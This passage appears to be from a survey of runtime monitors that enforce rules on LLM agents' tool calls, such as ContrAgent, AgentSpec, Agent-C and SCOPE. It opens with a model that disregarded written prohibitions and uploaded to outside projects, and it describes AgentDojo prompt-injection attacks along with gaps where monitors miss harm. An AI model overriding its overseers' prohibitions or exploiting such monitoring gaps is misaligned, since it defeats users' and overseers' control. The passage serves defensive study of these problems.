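The Mythos 5 replays are the best evidence for this position. The clarifications and the prohibition were all text, which the model could disregard. A network rule blocking uploads to outside projects would have stopped the attack whatever the model concluded about the maintainer. But someone has to name a forbidden action before a rule can block it. Companies train models on a constitution largely because they cannot list every harmful action, and a firewall cannot detect a misleading answer to a customer.

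The case for explicit rules therefore depends on the action. Overseers can easily specify and block actions such as opening an account on an outside website or publishing a software package, and the 2026 incidents give no reason to leave those decisions to what the model learned. Nobody has a comparable rule for whether advice is honest or a summary is fair, so for those judgments overseers still depend on what the model learned and on how much of it their tests can reveal.

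## Rules enforced by software outside the agent

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "refund order 17, $40" that other software carries out. A runtime monitor between the agent and that software applies its rules to each proposed call and the history of earlier calls and their results. It then allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person, and the model cannot override this decision.

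### Shields for learning agents

An agent that learns by trial and error may have to take a dangerous action to learn that it is dangerous. To prevent this, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a program called a shield to the learning process. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. In both cases, the shield should interfere only when an action could lead to a safety violation.

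A shield has to plan ahead. Suppose a car is 5 meters from a cliff, moving at 3 meters per second, and can slow down by 1 meter per second every second. If it brakes now, it travels 2 meters in the next second and 1 meter in the second after that, and stops 2 meters short of the edge. If it first keeps its speed for one second, it has 2 meters left and needs 3 to stop. The shield must therefore forbid the car from keeping its speed now, although the car would still be on solid ground a second later.

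Alshiekh and colleagues compute which actions are safe in advance, by treating the system and its environment as players in a game. They find all the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does, and a program called a shield allows only actions that keep the system in those states. This requires a model of the environment, though a rough one is enough if it errs on the side of caution. Nobody has such a model for most office work, so monitors for language-model agents usually check only whether the next tool call breaks a rule, given what has already happened.

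### A refund rule in four steps

Take the rule "no refund before the customer's identity is checked". With the temporal operators that TLPlan uses, it becomes:

(not refund **until** identity checked) or **always** not refund

The second half is there because "until" requires the check to happen at some point, and a session with no check and no refund is harmless. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a formula of the same form for refunds that need a policy check. Their monitor, ContrAgent, updates its formulas by progression, the method TLPlan uses to prune its search. For the refund rule, a short session might look like this:

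| Step | Proposed call | Rule after the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | look up order 17 | unchanged | allow |
| 2 | refund order 17 | FALSE | block |
| 3 | check identity (result: match) | TRUE | allow |
| 4 | refund order 17 | TRUE | allow |

At step 2, the first half of the formula fails because no identity check has happened yet, and the second half fails because this is a refund. ContrAgent removes the blocked call from the history, which restores the rule to its earlier form. It also tells the agent which rule it broke and what to do first. The agent then checks the customer's identity, and its second attempt succeeds.

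After step 3 the rule stays satisfied, so the monitor would also allow a refund on another customer's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this kind of gap by including data in its rules. Its agent can open an order only after successfully looking up the customer who owns that order.

### When an event is reported wrongly

The monitor relies on other software to report that an identity check took place and does not check anyone's identity itself. If the result at step 3 is "no match" but the connecting code records every completed check as "identity checked", the formula still becomes TRUE, and the monitor allows a refund to a stranger at step 4. The monitor guarantees only that the recorded history satisfies the rule.

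*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake of this kind. The study's software recognized approvals by keywords in tool names. One keyword, "ack", also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, so ordinary calls counted as approvals. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, the share of successful attacks that their rules detected rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

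In *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, Qu (2026) proves a bound for a related case, where a planner commits to a plan only after checking it against reported facts. If the check is sound, the chance that the plan cannot work is at most the sum of the error rates of the reported facts. By the same reasoning, if a refund depends on three reports and each is wrong at most 1% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 3%, whether or not the errors are independent.

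### What the monitors stop and what they cost

In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One example rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user if not. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action, or make the language model reconsider.

Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three kinds of agents:

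- **Coding agent:** it received 750 risky requests in 25 categories. In two categories, its programs did not contain the flaw that the request called for. In the others it tried to run 364 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 91%. People inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run as harmless.
- **Household robot:** without rules, it completed up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.
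- **Self-driving car:** in eight situations where the driving software had broken a traffic law or got stuck, the rules prevented the problem every time.

Loading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds and checking it took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the coding agent and the robot took 10 to 25 seconds per task. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the 91% does not show how well such rules handle risks that nobody has described. An auditor also has to read the code behind each check. The rule about pouring liquids, which alone prevented 96 of the robot's hazards, depends on a list of objects that may get wet.

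Kamath and colleagues compared AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C, on the shop and airline tasks of tau-bench. Three open-weight models kept to the written policy in 38% of runs without a monitor, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C rejects any call that breaks a rule and has the model generate another. This design guarantees full compliance, provided that the formal rules capture the policy and no other program changes the data in the meantime.

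The agents also got more done with a monitor, which is more informative. With the largest model, the agent completed 26% of shop tasks within the policy without a monitor, 37% with AgentSpec and 53% with Agent-C. On airline tasks, AgentSpec was slightly ahead of Agent-C, at 39% to 36%. The average task took 333 seconds without a monitor, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C.

ContrAgent is more recent and adds two features that help an auditor. It tests whether all the rules can hold together and lists the smallest sets of rules that conflict, work that TLPlan left to its users. A rule can also include an assumption, such as that a policy service supplies valid data, so a report shows whether the agent or its surroundings were at fault.

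Xiao and colleagues tested it on customer-service procedures in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
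| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

When the procedure was in the prompt, the agent refused many permitted tasks, and it refused more as procedures grew longer. With a weaker model, the prompt's score on forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Even with the monitor, the weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks, 68% instead of 90%, because a monitor cannot make an agent more capable.

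The 98% may not hold elsewhere. Xiao and colleagues also applied the same rules to 5,435 recorded runs in which 23 different models had broken a procedure, and the rules caught only about 75% of these runs. Correcting the most important event report in the recordings raised this by 0.3 percentage points. In most of the missed runs, the model had broken a requirement that the library had no rule for.

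### Turning a prose policy into a program

Most policies exist only as prose, so they have to be translated into rules that software can enforce. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, about 96% of what these rules blocked was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow, such as a coding rule that protected only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were too rigid, such as a guideline about pouring liquids safely that became a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. In ContrAgent, a language model also drafts the formulas, but the software translates each one back into English for a person to review, and the running monitor doesn't use a language model.

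These methods work for policies about calls, amounts and order. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) is designed for policies that also depend on what a text means. It is unrelated to Estlin's planner of the same name. SCOPE turns a policy into a program with three kinds of parts: small questions, usually yes-or-no, that a cheap language model answers; exact functions, called extractors, that count words or pull out a passage; and Python code that combines the results.

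One of its policies requires a customer-service agent to connect the customer with a human after the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, and not before. A program for checking this works as follows:

1. Give the model the whole conversation and ask whether the customer raised one unresolved request at least three times.
2. Use an extractor to cut out the agent's last reply.
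3. Give the model only that reply and ask whether it connects the customer with a human.
4. If the two answers are the same, return "True", meaning that the agent acted correctly. Otherwise return "False".

Claude Opus 4.8 writes and revises the program in up to eight rounds. In each round it looks for the question or line of code that caused each wrong verdict. Other agents then invent cases that the program is likely to get wrong, and a "teacher" model reads the full policy to label them. The counterexample loop for planning heuristics is similar, but uses a program instead of a language model to do the checking.

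In another task, the program audits an automated critic of fitness messages. Each message must be a single sentence of fewer than 18 words. In an invented case, the critic rejected a two-sentence message for containing "three separate statements joined by semicolons". The rejection was correct, but the evidence was made up, which the policy counts as a bug in the critic. The program missed the bug because it checked only that the message had more than one sentence, an omission that is visible in the code.

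An exact extractor can still be wrong. The one in this program treats a period followed by a space and a capital letter as the end of a sentence, so it would find two sentences in "Ask Dr. Lee about your knee."

Mazza and Levi tested SCOPE on four tasks. They developed the programs with GPT-5.4 nano answering the questions, then also ran them with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. For comparison, they gave GPT-5.4 nano and the much stronger GPT-5.5 the whole policy as a prompt. The figures are accuracy, except for the dashboard task, where they measure the overlap with the correct set of tiles:

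| What the program decides | GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | GPT-5.4 nano, program | DeepSeek, program | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the critic judge a fitness message correctly? | 60% | 85% | 78% | 94% |
| Did the agent bring in a human exactly when it should? | 56% | 82% | 91% | 89% |
| Is a research agent's plan valid? | 59% | 87% | 86% | 89% |
| Which dashboard tiles does the user mean? | 38% | 78% | 89% | 82% |

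The test sets had only 71 to 286 cases each, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gain over giving the same small model the whole policy is much larger. Running the programs on an inexpensive model would cost 9 to 47 times less than giving the policy to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The verdicts are also more stable. Over five runs of the dashboard task, DeepSeek and a Qwen model running the program changed their answers on 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stable verdicts are easier to audit, but a program can repeat the same error every time.

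SCOPE offers no formal guarantee. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on how the teacher model interprets the policy, and no proof covers cases the teacher never saw. When the program runs, another language model answers its questions. An auditor can trace a verdict to a "yes" to a particular question, but not to the model's reason for it.

### What enforced rules leave out

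A monitor can enforce a rule only if the software records the events that the rule names. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text in emails and web pages to make an agent work against its user. They used five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking. The logic could distinguish an approved payment from an unapproved one, but the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type.

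Other harms involve no suspicious tool call. On the same benchmark, Xiao and colleagues' rules cut the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. In 82% of the attacks that still succeeded, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and in others the harm was in its written reply. A program like SCOPE's could assess such replies, but without a formal guarantee.

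Required actions are also harder to enforce than prohibitions. If a confirmation message must follow every refund, no single call breaks the rule, because the agent might still send the message later. ContrAgent can remind the agent and record a violation when the session ends, but by then the refund has already been issued.

A count of violations can also mislead. Xiao and colleagues applied their rules to recorded customer-service runs in which Claude 3.7 had reached the right result. Between 97% and 99% of the runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, a much less serious violation than an unauthorized refund.

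A blocked call does not show why the agent proposed it. At step 2 of the refund example, the agent may have forgotten the identity check, misunderstood the policy, or intended to pay a stranger. The monitor's record is the same in all three cases, and blocking the call does not change the agent's weights. To find out the reason, an overseer needs other evidence, such as the agent's visible reasoning. The reason matters most for actions that no rule covers, because an agent that meant to pay a stranger may try something else next.

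A reasonable reply is that preventing the worst outcomes does not require knowing the agent's reasons. Many of those outcomes depend on a few kinds of action, such as transferring money or deleting stored data, and a short list of rules can require a person's approval for each. ContrAgent's results support this, since its verdicts did not depend on which model was acting and its checks took little time. The reply does not cover harm the agent does through words.

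Even a short list needs good records. Kekatos and colleagues' general rules would have sent almost four in five harmless banking runs to a person for review, and reviewers who see that many false alarms may start approving everything. Recording who approved which payment would remove many of these false alarms without changing the rules.
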